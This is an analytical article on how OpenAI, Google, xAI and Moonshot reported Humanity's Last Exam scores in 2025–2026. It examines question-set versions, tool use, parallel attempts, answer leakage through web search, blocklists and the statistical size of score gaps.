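# How AI labs used Humanity's Last Exam scores in model launches, 2025

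## What is Humanity's Last Exam, and what can change a model's score on it?

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a test for AI models made up of 2,500 questions in mathematics, the natural sciences, engineering, the humanities and other fields. Most are at graduate level or beyond, and each has a short answer that its writer already knows. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers, released the first version in January 2025. Within weeks, AI companies were quoting HLE scores in model launches. The companies tested under different conditions, and some of those conditions can change a score by more than the gap between two rival models.

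The makers wanted a harder test because the older ones no longer distinguished good models from better ones. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) notes that leading models already scored above 90% on MMLU, a widely used exam that covers many academic subjects.

### How the makers chose the questions

Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries wrote the questions. Most were professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes ($5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500) and offered co-authorship of the paper to anyone whose question was accepted. In one question, a model must translate a Palmyrene inscription from a Roman tombstone. In another, it must say how many paired tendons a certain small bone in hummingbirds supports. In the final version, 24% of the questions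 are multiple-choice, with five or more options, and the rest require an exact short answer.

The organisers tested each question on the leading models of the day before sending it to human reviewers, and rejected it if the models could answer it. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the paper on the exam published in *Nature* in 2026, lists the models as OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, plus OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview for questions without an image. Every model had to fail an exact-answer question, but one was allowed to get a multiple-choice question right, since it could have guessed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped the contributors refine these questions, and a second round of review determined the final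 set. Reviewers did not have to verify a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes, which left room for the errors that outside critics later reported.

On the exam's first version, GPT-4o scored 3.3%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.3%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 5.0% and o1 9.1%. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that cannot read images, scored 9.4% on the text-only questions. These scores are low partly because of how the exam was built, as Phan and colleagues acknowledged. The organisers had used the first four models to filter the questions and had removed most of those that the models could answer. The 4 models' remaining scores came largely from lucky guesses and from models answering differently on a second try. DeepSeek-R1 was not part of the filter, which makes its narrow lead over o1 hard to interpret. The filter's effect should not be overstated, though, because Claude 4 Sonnet, which came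 out after the exam, still scored only 7.8% in the makers' later tests.

Phan and colleagues predicted that, given the pace of AI development, models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025, which gave companies a specific score and date to aim for. They didn't attach a probability or say whether a model that searched the web would count. In Scale AI's launch announcement, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, was more cautious and said nobody could predict how fast the models would advance. He had reason to be careful, because the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems he released in 2021, had risen from below 10% to above 90% in three years. The discussion section in *Nature* still warns that models can saturate a benchmark quickly, but it omits the 50% forecast.

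### Versions and subsets

The exam shrank during its first months. The January paper describes 3,000 public questions. An intermediate version, still shown on Scale Labs' leaderboard page *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)*, had 2,700. The organisers fixed the final set of 2,500 on April 3, 2025, the date xAI gives for the version it used. The *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, lists a 2,500-question "May 2025 revision", which appears to be the same set.

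The organisers removed two kinds of question in April, according to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the current leaderboard page. The first kind contained errors that outsiders had correctly reported under a reward programme, which closed on March 21. The second kind was too easy to look up. To find these, the organisers searched for questions that a model with web search got right and a model without it got wrong, then checked each one by hand. They replaced some of the deleted questions with others from a reserve pool.

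Scale Labs reports that models scored about the same before and after the searchable questions were removed. The five models with published scores on both the first and the final version all dropped by 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points, but the organisers had also changed how they marked answers, so the cause is unclear. The result is also weak evidence about models that browse, because the official leaderboard concentrates on models without tools. Browsing models had the most to gain from the searchable questions. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that Deep Research had scored 26.6% on a version of the exam that still included them.

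A larger source of confusion is that the exam has both a full set of 2,500 questions and a text-only subset of 2,158, which leaves out every question that needs an image. Artificial Analysis uses the 2,158 figure, as does *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*, which is run by the video-call company Zoom and includes one of Zoom's own systems. The exam's makers say about 14% of the final questions require an image, which matches the 342 (13.7%) missing from the subset. *ReThinker* (2026), a paper on scientific reasoning, does not distinguish between the two sets and describes the exam itself as having 2,158 questions. Mathematics makes up a larger share of the subset, with 976 questions (45%), than of the full set, where EvalScope, a software package for running benchmarks, counts 1,021 (41%).

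Scores on the subset usually run higher. The full-set score is a weighted average:

full-set score = 0.863 × text-only score + 0.137 × image-question score

The Chinese company Moonshot reported that its 2026 model Kimi K2.5 Thinking scored 50.2% on the full set and 51.8% on the text-only subset, which implies about 40% on the image questions. For most models on both of Zoom's lists, the two scores differ by around 2 points. The exception is xAI's Grok 4 Heavy, which scored 44.4% on the full set and 50.7% on the text-only subset. If xAI measured both under the same conditions, the model answered only about 5% of the image questions correctly.

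### Tools, attempts, thinking and marking

The other conditions concern how a model works on a question and how the tester marks the answer.

| Condition | Meaning | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The model may search the web and run code while answering | Up |
| Blocklist | The tester bars a browsing model from certain websites, to limit answer leakage (the model finding the exam's published answers) | Down, where the model would have found answers there |
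| Parallel attempts | The system runs several attempts at a question at once and combines them or chooses among them | Up |
| Thinking budget | The amount of reasoning a model may write out before it answers | Up, possibly only to a point |
| Judge model | The AI model that decides whether an answer matches the reference answer | Either way |

Tools can raise a model's score substantially. The exam's makers measured OpenAI's GPT-5 at 25.3%, while OpenAI reported 35.2% for the same model with tools. The figures come from different testers, so the 10-point difference is only a rough guide to the effect of tools. Some of the gain is legitimate, since a model can use code for long calculations and search to find an obscure paper.

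Answer leakage may account for the rest. The questions and answers are public, and search engines have indexed copies of them, along with papers and blog posts that discuss them. Zoom warns that this may inflate the scores of models that browse without a blocklist, and that blocking Hugging Face, the site that hosts the exam, would not be enough. Zoom marks the systems on its list whose makers mention some filtering, but it does not estimate how many points leakage adds, a number that would matter a good deal for the 2025 claims.

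Leakage can also happen in training, and a browsing blocklist doesn't prevent that. For that reason, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* lists models released after the exam separately from earlier ones. The organisers also keep a private set of similar questions. A model that had merely memorised the public answers would score noticeably worse on the private set than on the public one. But Scale Labs publishes no scores on the private set, so outsiders cannot compare the two.

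There are better figures for parallel attempts, because several companies reported scores for the same model with and without them. Each company tested its own model. With parallel attempts, Grok 4 went from 38.6% to 44.4% on the full set. On the text-only subset, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking went from 44.9% to 51.0%, and Alibaba's Tongyi-DeepResearch from 32.9% to 38.3%. The gains ranged from 5.4 to 6.1 points. A gain makes sense, because a model that reaches the right answer on some tries and gives varied wrong answers on the others will do better if the system takes the most common answer.

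The usual scoring rule, pass@1, allows this. Under this rule, which Artificial Analysis follows, a system submits one answer per question, and its score is the share of those answers that are correct. A system that makes eight attempts in the background and submits one answer still follows the rule, so a reader can't tell from "pass@1" alone how much work went into each answer.

More thinking also helps, though it is less clear up to what point. The exam's makers sorted the answers of six reasoning models by length and found that accuracy rose steadily with each doubling, up to about 16,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), and then fell. They concluded that a bigger reasoning budget is not always better. But they did not test a model with different budgets on the same question. Models tend to give longer answers to hard questions and to get more of them wrong, which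 alone could explain the fall. Artificial Analysis made a more direct comparison by testing one model at two settings. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 54.9% at its maximum effort setting and 54.4% at the one below, which is practically no difference.

The choice of judge model probably affects scores least. The judge is given the reference answer and only has to decide whether the model's answer agrees with it, allowing for equivalent forms such as a decimal in place of a fraction. A more lenient judge gives higher scores. Scale Labs expects small differences in borderline cases, such as how much rounding to accept, and asks testers to publish the judge and the instructions they used. The exam's makers first used GPT-4o and later o3-mini, both OpenAI models, while *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a project that converts many benchmarks to one format, used GPT-5 to check its version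 of the exam.

### How large a gap has to be

Suppose two companies did test under identical conditions. Their scores would still carry sampling error, because another 2,500 questions of the same kind would have produced slightly different percentages. For a model that answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error is

√( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

At a score of 44% on 2,500 questions, the standard error is 0.99 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends about twice that far on each side, which matches Scale Labs' leaderboard, where one model is listed at 44.32 ± 1.95. The standard error is larger with fewer questions, and at the same score it is over 3 points for the 249 questions used in the Harbor check.

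A comparison of two models has to allow for the error in both scores. If one gets 46% and the other 44%, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points. Two equally good models would score at least 2 points apart roughly 15% of the time, so a 2-point gap is weak evidence that one model is better. The gap must be nearly 3 points to meet the conventional 95% standard. Scale Labs ranks one model above another only when their confidence intervals do not overlap, which requires a gap of almost 4 points at these scores.

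That calculation treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions. When both models take the same exam, a paired comparison can be sharper, because the questions that both get right or both get wrong say nothing about which is better. Let *b* be the share of questions that only the first model answers correctly and *c* the share that only the second does. The gap is *b* − *c*, and its standard error is

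√( (*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²) / *n* )

If the models differ on 12% of the questions, with one alone right on 7% and the other alone right on 5%, the standard error falls to 0.7 points and the 2-point gap becomes fairly strong evidence. If they differ on 30%, the standard error is 1.1 points and the evidence remains doubtful. Working this out requires a record of which questions each model got right, which the two percentages in a launch announcement don't provide. Such records are patchy, and the one Stanford AIMS Lab has published for 19 models and 1,792 questions has 39% of its entries filled in.

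## What did OpenAI and Google claim, with and without tools?

When OpenAI discussed Humanity's Last Exam in the text of a launch announcement, it quoted scores from systems that could search the web and run code. Google usually quoted scores from models without tools. OpenAI also published some scores without tools, and Google published some with them, mostly in charts and tables.

The table lists the scores OpenAI and Google reported for their own systems. Deep Research and ChatGPT agent are ChatGPT features that browse the web for the user, and o3 and GPT-5 are OpenAI models. Deep Think is a mode of Google's Gemini models that follows several lines of reasoning at once.

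| Date | System | Without tools | With tools | Question set | Parallel attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2, 2025 | Deep Research | – | 26.6% | First version | None reported |
| Mar 25, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.8% | – | Early version | None reported |
| Apr 16, 2025 | o3 | 20.3% | 24.9% | Early version | None reported |
| May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, updated | 17.8% | – | Not stated | None reported |
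| Mid-2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, updated again | 21.6% | – | Not stated | None reported |
| Jul 17, 2025 | ChatGPT agent | – | 41.6% | Full set | No |
| Jul 17, 2025 | ChatGPT agent | – | 44.4% | Full set | Up to eight |
| Aug 1, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 34.8% | – | Not stated | Yes |
| Aug 7, 2025 | GPT-5 | 24.8% | 35.2% | Full set | None reported |
| Aug 7, 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 30.7% | 42.0% | Full set | Yes |
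| Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.5% | 45.8% | Full set | None reported |
| Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 41.0% | – | Not stated | Yes |
| Late 2025 | Gemini Deep Research agent | – | 46.4% | Not stated | None reported |
| Feb 12, 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think, upgraded | 48.4% | 53.4% | Full set | Yes |

### Deep Research and o3

OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) announced a "new high" of 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam for Deep Research, which browses for 5 to 30 minutes and then writes a report with citations. It ran on an early version of the then-unreleased o3, optimised for web browsing and data analysis. The next-highest score in OpenAI's table was 13.0%, from o3-mini at its high setting, and o1 scored 9.1%.

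Deep Research could browse and run Python, while the other entries in the comparison had no tools. DeepSeek-R1 and both settings of o3-mini took only the text-only subset. OpenAI noted both differences in footnotes under the table. The difference in tools matters much more than the use of the subset, which probably helped those models slightly because scores on it usually run higher.

OpenAI gave no score for the Deep Research model without tools, so the table doesn't show how much of its 17.5-point lead over o1 came from using them. The finished o3 later scored 20.3% without tools, which allows a rough estimate. If the Deep Research model was about as good, about 11 points of the lead came from the model and 6 from the tools.

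In the announcement, OpenAI did not say whether it kept the model from finding leaked answers to Humanity's Last Exam. It blocked several websites for GAIA, another test in the same announcement, because it had found that GAIA's answers were widely available online. OpenAI may have used the same blocks for both tests, and fewer copies of Humanity's Last Exam would have been online because it was only weeks old. But this version of the exam still included the easily searched questions.

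OpenAI presented o3's exam scores in a chart. Beebom, a technology news site, reported them as 20.32% without tools and 24.9% with tools. Later tables support the score without tools. Google DeepMind listed o3 at 20.3% in May, and OpenAI listed it at 20.2% in August, on a newer version of the exam. With tools, o3 scored 1.7 points less than Deep Research had in February.

The gap has several possible explanations. OpenAI had trained the Deep Research model specifically for browsing and gave it many minutes per question, whereas o3 typically answers in under a minute. OpenAI had also tightened its rules against leakage by April. The gap is also small enough that it could be due to chance.

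In the o3 announcement, OpenAI (2025) warned readers not to compare AIME scores obtained with tools to those obtained without them. AIME is a mathematics competition whose problems are much easier for a model that can run code. The warning applies equally to the table OpenAI had published for Deep Research ten weeks earlier.

### How OpenAI tried to stop models finding the answers

The o3 announcement was also the first of these launches in which OpenAI explained how it dealt with leakage on this exam. The procedure had four steps:

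1. OpenAI blocked the domains where it had already seen the model find answers.
2. A second model, the monitor, read every token of each attempt.
3. The monitor marked an attempt as suspicious if it involved a page, file or snippet whose main purpose was to give the exact answer to that question, such as a grading key or a discussion quoting the finished answer. Manuals, scholarly papers and reputable articles were acceptable, even if they happened to contain the answer.
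4. OpenAI counted every suspicious attempt as wrong.

The last step is strict, because the model might have reached the right answer without the suspicious page. The third step draws a sensible line too, since looking things up in papers is a legitimate use of search.

A blocklist built from past cases still misses sites that nobody has caught yet, and the monitor can misjudge a page. OpenAI did not say in the announcement how many attempts the monitor rejected or how often the monitor was wrong. Without those numbers, outsiders can't work out how far the safeguards lowered the score or how much leakage they missed.

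OpenAI reported that most rejected attempts involved problems whose exact solutions were on several websites unrelated to the exam. This suggests that, once the worst domains were blocked, copies of the exam were a smaller problem than some questions having never been original or having had their solutions published since. The exam's makers were trying to remove easily searched questions at about the same time, but o3's launch scores came from what OpenAI later described as a former version of the exam.

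OpenAI used nearly the same procedure for ChatGPT agent in July. The only visible change was that the monitor read everything the tools returned, whereas in April it had read all the tokens in an attempt.

### ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

ChatGPT agent combined Deep Research with the ability to operate websites. It had a visual browser, a text browser, a terminal for running code and direct access to other services. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) claimed a "new pass@1 SOTA" (state of the art, or best result so far) of 41.6%, 15 points above Deep Research's score five and a half months earlier.

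OpenAI then ran up to eight attempts at each question in parallel and kept the one in which the agent expressed the most confidence. This raised the score by 2.8 points to 44.4%, about half the gain that xAI, Moonshot and Alibaba reported from parallel attempts. One possible reason is that a model can be most confident in a wrong answer, and the system then discards a right one.

OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT agent's 41.6% was a record depended on the term "pass@1". xAI had already reported 44.4% for Grok 4 Heavy, but that model uses parallel attempts. OpenAI used "pass@1" to mean a single run, which is stricter than the usual rule and excluded Grok 4 Heavy.

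Three weeks later, on August 7, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro. GPT-5 Pro uses longer reasoning and parallel computation, but a press transcription of OpenAI's chart labels its scores "pass@1". If the chart itself used that label, OpenAI had switched to the looser meaning of the term.

The main text of OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reports record results in mathematics, coding, image understanding and health, and one for GPT-5 Pro on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. It gives no score for Humanity's Last Exam, which appears in a chart and a footnote. According to the footnote, the scores differ slightly from OpenAI's earlier figures because those came from an older version of the exam.

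OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) gives scores without tools of 24.8% for GPT-5, 20.2% for o3 and 14.7% for the smaller o4-mini. At launch, o3 had scored slightly higher, at 20.3%.

The transcription comes from Stark (2025), in *GPT-5*, an article on the culture and technology site Stark Insider, and some of its rows are wrong. It lists ChatGPT agent's 41.6% as a score without tools, for example, and 14.7% as a second run of o3, when that number belongs to o4-mini. The four rows for GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro look sound, though:

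- GPT-5 Pro's 42.0% with tools matches the 42% in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI unveils GPT-5, a new flagship AI model with high accuracy* (2025).
- GPT-5's 35.2% with tools matches the figure that OpenAI reported.
- GPT-5's 24.8% without tools matches the developer announcement.
- GPT-5 Pro's 30.7% without tools has no second source here, but it sits between rows that do.

According to the transcription, the tool scores came from Python and web search with a blocklist.

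Stark's version of the chart shows only OpenAI systems, and the developer table also compares only OpenAI models. The chart therefore very likely left out all rivals, including Grok 4 Heavy, which SiliconANGLE put at around 44%, just ahead of GPT-5 Pro.

GPT-5 Pro scored 0.4 points higher than a single run of ChatGPT agent and 2.4 points lower than the agent's best result, so it had not clearly beaten OpenAI's own product from July. That left OpenAI little to announce on this exam, which is an ordinary reason to leave a score out of the text. The chart could still mislead, because GPT-5 Pro came first in it. Stark wrote in the caption that GPT-5 Pro "leads the field", but the chart compared it only with other OpenAI products.

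### Google's scores without tools

Google made its first claim of the year on March 25, when it launched Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Gemini 2.5*, Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called the model's 18.8% state of the art "across models without tool use" (Kavukcuoglu, 2025). He needed the qualification because OpenAI's Deep Research had scored 26.6% with tools the month before.

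Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead lasted three weeks, until o3 scored 20.3% without tools. In Google DeepMind's table for the May version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model scored 17.8%, behind o3. Google had changed the model since March, and possibly the version of the exam, so the one-point fall from 18.8% is hard to interpret.

Another update put Gemini back in front, with Google DeepMind listing it at 21.6% to o3's 20.3%. That gap is little more than one standard error if both models took the full 2,500 questions. In the announcement text, Google claimed only "top-tier performance", which was fair given the small gap.

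Gemini 2.5 Deep Think produced a much larger lead in August. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) gives these scores, all without tools:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 34.8% |
| Grok 4 | 25.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% |
| o3 | 20.3% |

Google DeepMind said that it had compared only models without tools "to ensure fair comparison". This avoids the largest source of unfairness in OpenAI's February table, but the comparison is still unfair because Deep Think explores several hypotheses in parallel and Google's table includes no rival that does the same, such as Grok 4 Heavy.

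Parallel thinking probably doesn't account for all of Deep Think's 13-point gain over Gemini 2.5 Pro, because other companies gained only 5 or 6 points from parallel attempts. Google had also let Deep Think reason for longer, used new training techniques and given it a collection of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems, which make up a large part of the exam.

Google DeepMind took its Gemini scores from the Gemini app, where Deep Think automatically uses web search and code, according to Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app*. Google published Deep Think's result as a score without tools, so it presumably switched these off for the test, but the model card does not describe how.

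In November, Pichai's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* reported two scores without tools: 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro and 41.0% for Gemini 3 Deep Think, which was still with safety testers. When Deep Think reached subscribers on December 4, Tulsee Doshi (2025), a product director at Google, repeated the 41.0% in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, called it "industry leading", and attributed it to parallel reasoning. The post labeled the score as without tools, but it omitted the qualifier "among models without tools" that Google had used in earlier claims. GPT-5 Pro and ChatGPT agent had both scored higher with tools.

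Google DeepMind's product page also listed a higher score for Gemini 3 Pro, 45.8% with search and code, but left the matching cells blank for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Google may simply have had no figures to use for those models. Still, readers couldn't use the page to compare Gemini with its rivals when all of them had tools.

Google's 45.8% with tools was above the 44.4% that xAI claimed for Grok 4 Heavy on the full set. But xAI had also published 50.7% for the text-only subset, and a headline score with tools would have invited that comparison. Google had a much clearer lead without tools, 11 points above GPT-5.1's 26.5%.

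Google did headline a score with tools for one product, a web-searching research agent built on Gemini 3 Pro. Analytics India Magazine's *Google’s New Deep Research Agent Scores SoTA Results on Benchmarks* reported 46.4% for the agent and 38.9% for GPT-5 Pro. OpenAI had reported 42.0% for GPT-5 Pro with tools, which would reduce the agent's lead from 7.5 points to 4.4. A different search engine, blocklist or question set could produce the 3.1-point difference between the two GPT-5 Pro scores.

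### What happened when both settings stood side by side

Google upgraded Deep Think on February 12, 2026. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* again gave only the score without tools, 48.4%, and so did the news report by 9to5Google (2026). The product page, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*, has both settings, this time with the rivals' cells filled in:

| Model | Without tools | With search and code | Gain |
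|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Think, February 2026 | 48.4% | 53.4% | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.0% | 53.1% | 13.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.5% | 45.8% | 8.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 34.5% | 45.5% | 11.0 |

Without tools, Deep Think led Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by 8.4 points, or about 210 of the 2,500 questions. That lead is six times the standard error of the difference, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. With tools, the two models were effectively tied, with Deep Think ahead by 0.3 points, or seven or eight questions.

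This may be partly because parallel thinking and web search help with some of the same questions. If Deep Think could already answer a question by reasoning about it from several directions, looking it up added nothing. Anthropic's search tools may also have been better, or more answers may have leaked through.

The scores in the table come from different sources, which makes it hard to choose between these explanations. Google DeepMind states in its method sheet, *Model Evaluation* (2026), that it measured Deep Think itself and took Gemini 3 Pro's score from Scale AI's leaderboard. The scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 are the ones Anthropic and OpenAI reported. For the runs with tools, Google DeepMind blocked Gemini from sites that might contain the exam's answers, such as Hugging Face.

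The 8.4-point lead without tools compares Google's measurement with Anthropic's, but it is large enough that modest differences in method would not erase it. Such differences could erase the 0.3-point lead with tools. Each company used its own search system and its own rules for blocking sites, and a few leaked answers on either side would be enough to reverse the order.

The order did reverse for another Google model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* shows the model scoring 44.4% without tools, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 at 40.0%, and 51.4% with tools, behind Claude at 53.1%. The first gap is about three standard errors and the second only slightly more than one, so the evidence that Gemini was better without tools is much stronger than the evidence that Claude was better with them.

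## How did xAI and Moonshot reach scores of 45 to 51 percent?

xAI and Moonshot let their models search the web and run code, and they counted only the questions that need no image. The two scores above 50% also relied on parallel attempts. On the full set, the best score in either company's launch was 44.4%.

| Date | System | Without tools | With tools, full set | With tools, text-only subset | Parallel attempts |
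|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jul 9, 2025 | Grok 4 | 25.4% | 38.6% | 41.0% | None reported |
| Jul 9, 2025 | Grok 4 Heavy | – | 44.4% | 50.7% | Yes |
| Nov 6, 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 23.9% (text-only) | – | 44.9% | None reported |
| Nov 6, 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking, Heavy mode | – | – | 51.0% | Eight |

### xAI's two versions of the 50% claim

xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), the launch announcement from Elon Musk's AI company, describes a model trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) to run code, browse the web and choose its own search queries. Grok 4 Heavy runs several such agents in parallel and has them check one another's work.

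Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* reported Grok 4's scores on the full question set, where tools added 13.2 points and the parallel agents another 5.8. Leaving out the image questions added 6.3 more, slightly more than the parallel agents did.

xAI made the 50% claim twice in the announcement. In the section on Grok 4 Heavy, it called the system "the first model to score 50% on Humanity's Last Exam", with no qualifier. Further down, it gave the score as 50.7% and named the text-only subset.

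xAI did disclose the subset in other places too. Its chart captions distinguish the full set from the text-only subset, and at the launch event xAI's Tony Wu said that Grok 4 Heavy had solved over 50% of the text-based problems, according to Buntz (2025), in *xAI releases Grok 4, claiming Ph.D.-level smarts across all fields*. A careful reader could work out what the company had measured.

The unqualified sentence was still wrong as most readers would understand it. On Zoom's list of full-set scores, which uses the companies' own figures, the first system to reach 50% is OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, in December 2025. The exam's makers had singled out 50% in their forecast, so reaching it meant more than setting an ordinary record. The label was also easy to drop, and a month after the launch, researchers at Scale AI repeated the 50.7% without it.

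### What Grok 4 Heavy's scores imply about the image questions

Because xAI published scores for both sets, anyone can estimate how its models did on the 342 questions that need an image:

image questions correct = 2,500 × full-set score − 2,158 × text-only score

The 41.0% for Grok 4 comes from a footnote in which Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* quotes xAI's launch.

| System | Correct on the full set | Correct on the text-only subset | Implied correct on image questions |
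|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 965 | 885 | 80 (23%) |
| Grok 4 Heavy | 1,110 | 1,094 | 16 (5%) |

If the scores are comparable, Grok 4 Heavy correctly answered 209 more text questions than Grok 4 but 64 fewer image questions. Rounding in the published percentages could move each result by two or three questions, too few to matter here. There is no obvious reason why running several copies of a model would make it so much worse at image questions.

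If the image questions include the exam's usual share of multiple-choice questions, a system that guessed on those and missed all the others would also score just under 5%. The later model described in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* got 39.8% of the image questions right with tools.

The most likely explanation is that the two Heavy scores came from different setups. xAI may have given the system more computation in the text-only test, or the agents may not have received the images properly in the full-set test. xAI presented the results in separate charts, and the text-only chart plots accuracy against computation. If 80 of Grok 4 Heavy's correct full-set answers had been on image questions, as with Grok 4, its text-only score would have been 47.7%, short of 50%.

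The arithmetic doesn't prove this. Grok 4 Heavy may simply have handled images badly. Outsiders can't tell without a record of its answers, and they had little chance to rerun the test themselves. *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests AI models, notes that Grok 4 Heavy had no API (an interface for sending questions automatically). The version on xAI's website also searched the web so readily that it often found write-ups of the problems.

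### Kimi K2 Thinking's record

Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on November 6, 2025, according to the *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* from NIST, a US government agency. The model's weights are public, and Moonshot trained it to alternate between reasoning and using tools over hundreds of steps.

In the main text of the announcement, Moonshot AI claimed that its model scored a state-of-the-art 44.9% on the exam using search, Python and web browsing. The company described the exam as thousands of questions in more than 100 subjects and did not mention that the model had taken only the text questions. Moonshot's short launch post, quoted in the LessWrong article *Kimi K2 Thinking*, also left out the text-only restriction and did not mention the use of tools next to the score.

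Moonshot's Hugging Face model card labels the results "HLE (Text-only)", and the announcement's footnotes on rivals' scores also refer to the text-only subset. Moonshot had a good reason to use this subset, since Kimi K2 Thinking accepts only text, according to the specifications in NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2-Thinking* (2025). Counting all the image questions as wrong would have lowered the score from 44.9% to 38.8% only because the model cannot process images.

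The footnotes describe the test in more detail than xAI did:

- The model could take up to 120 steps per question, with up to 48,000 tokens of reasoning in each.
- When the accumulated material became too long for the model to read at once, the system hid the earlier tool results.
- OpenAI's o3-mini judged the answers, using the exam makers' own instructions word for word.
- Moonshot blocked access to Hugging Face.

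Moonshot AI also warned that the ordinary chat mode on its website used fewer tools and steps, so users might not see the same performance.

Kimi K2 Thinking owed its lead to tools. Artificial Analysis (2025) measured it at 22.3% without tools, behind GPT-5 at 26.5% and Grok 4 at 23.9%; *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models* lists all three scores. In Moonshot's table, tools raised Kimi's score by 21 points and GPT-5's by about 15. The larger gain fits a model trained for long chains of searches, but relying on search also makes the score more exposed to leaked answers.

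It is uncertain whether 44.9% was a record. Grok 4 Heavy had scored higher on the same subset in July, so the claim could hold only among systems that made a single attempt. Moonshot's table also omitted ChatGPT agent, which had scored 41.6% on the full set in a single run, or 1,040 correct answers. OpenAI never published separate scores for text and image questions, but if ChatGPT agent got fewer than about 71 (21%) of the 342 image questions right, it beat Kimi on the text questions.

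### What blocking Hugging Face did to the score

Moonshot AI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking could score 51.3% with Hugging Face unblocked, compared with 44.9% when it was blocked. The 6.4-point difference amounts to about 138 questions, twice Kimi's lead over GPT-5 in Moonshot's table, which was 3.2 points, or 69 questions.

The lead could still be real, because Moonshot said it had tested GPT-5 under the same conditions as Kimi, which presumably included the block. The lead is also about twice its standard error, so chance is not the most likely explanation. Comparing scores from tests with different blocklists is riskier, because the blocking alone could easily produce a 3-point lead.

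Moonshot deserves credit for publishing both numbers. It put the lower score in the headline and reported how much the block had lowered it. The higher score, 51.3%, beat Grok 4 Heavy's 50.7% and would have let Moonshot claim the overall record on the text-only subset with a single attempt per question.

The effect was much larger than earlier research suggested. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested three search agents from Perplexity on the exam in May and June 2025. For about 3.4% of the questions, the agents retrieved a copy of the exam with answers from Hugging Face. When the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%, which would change the overall score by half a point at most.

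Kimi may have found more because it could keep searching for 120 steps, or because more copies were online by November. Han and colleagues also tried search tools from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and found that they almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, possibly because the tools could not read the site's previews. Because the amount of leakage depends on the agent, readers have no standard correction to subtract from a score.

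That leaves Grok 4's scores with tools in doubt. xAI did not describe a blocklist in its announcement, and Zoom found no mention of filtering for either Grok 4 or Grok 4 Heavy. xAI may have filtered without saying so, but if it did not, leaked answers could have added anywhere from almost nothing to several points.

Moonshot's block was also incomplete, because answers appear on other sites. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, ran Alibaba's research agent on 149 of the exam's medical questions and found that it retrieved the answer outright for three of them. They estimated that leaks of all kinds inflated the score by up to 4 points. That estimate is shaky because it appears to rest on comparing the agent's overall score of 24.8% with its 20.8% on questions where no suspicious link turned up, which assumes that questions with and without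 such links were equally hard.

### Moonshot's tests of its rivals

Moonshot tested GPT-5 with tools on the text-only subset and got 41.7%, 3.2 points below its own model's 44.9%. OpenAI had published only a full-set score for GPT-5 with tools, 35.2%. Using that score would have given Moonshot a lead of 9.7 points.

The two GPT-5 scores are inconsistent, however. Moonshot's 41.7% means about 900 correct answers out of 2,158 text questions. OpenAI's 35.2% means 880 correct out of all 2,500 questions, including those with images. GPT-5 cannot have answered more text questions correctly than it did in total, so either the setups differed or the model's answers varied between runs.

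Variation between runs could account for a gap of 20 questions, but the real gap was probably wider. If GPT-5 got 80 image questions right in OpenAI's test, the number estimated for Grok 4, it got only 800 text questions right there, 100 fewer than in Moonshot's. A difference that large suggests that Moonshot's setup was more favorable to GPT-5 than OpenAI's. OpenAI may have blocked more websites, or Moonshot may have let GPT-5 search for longer.

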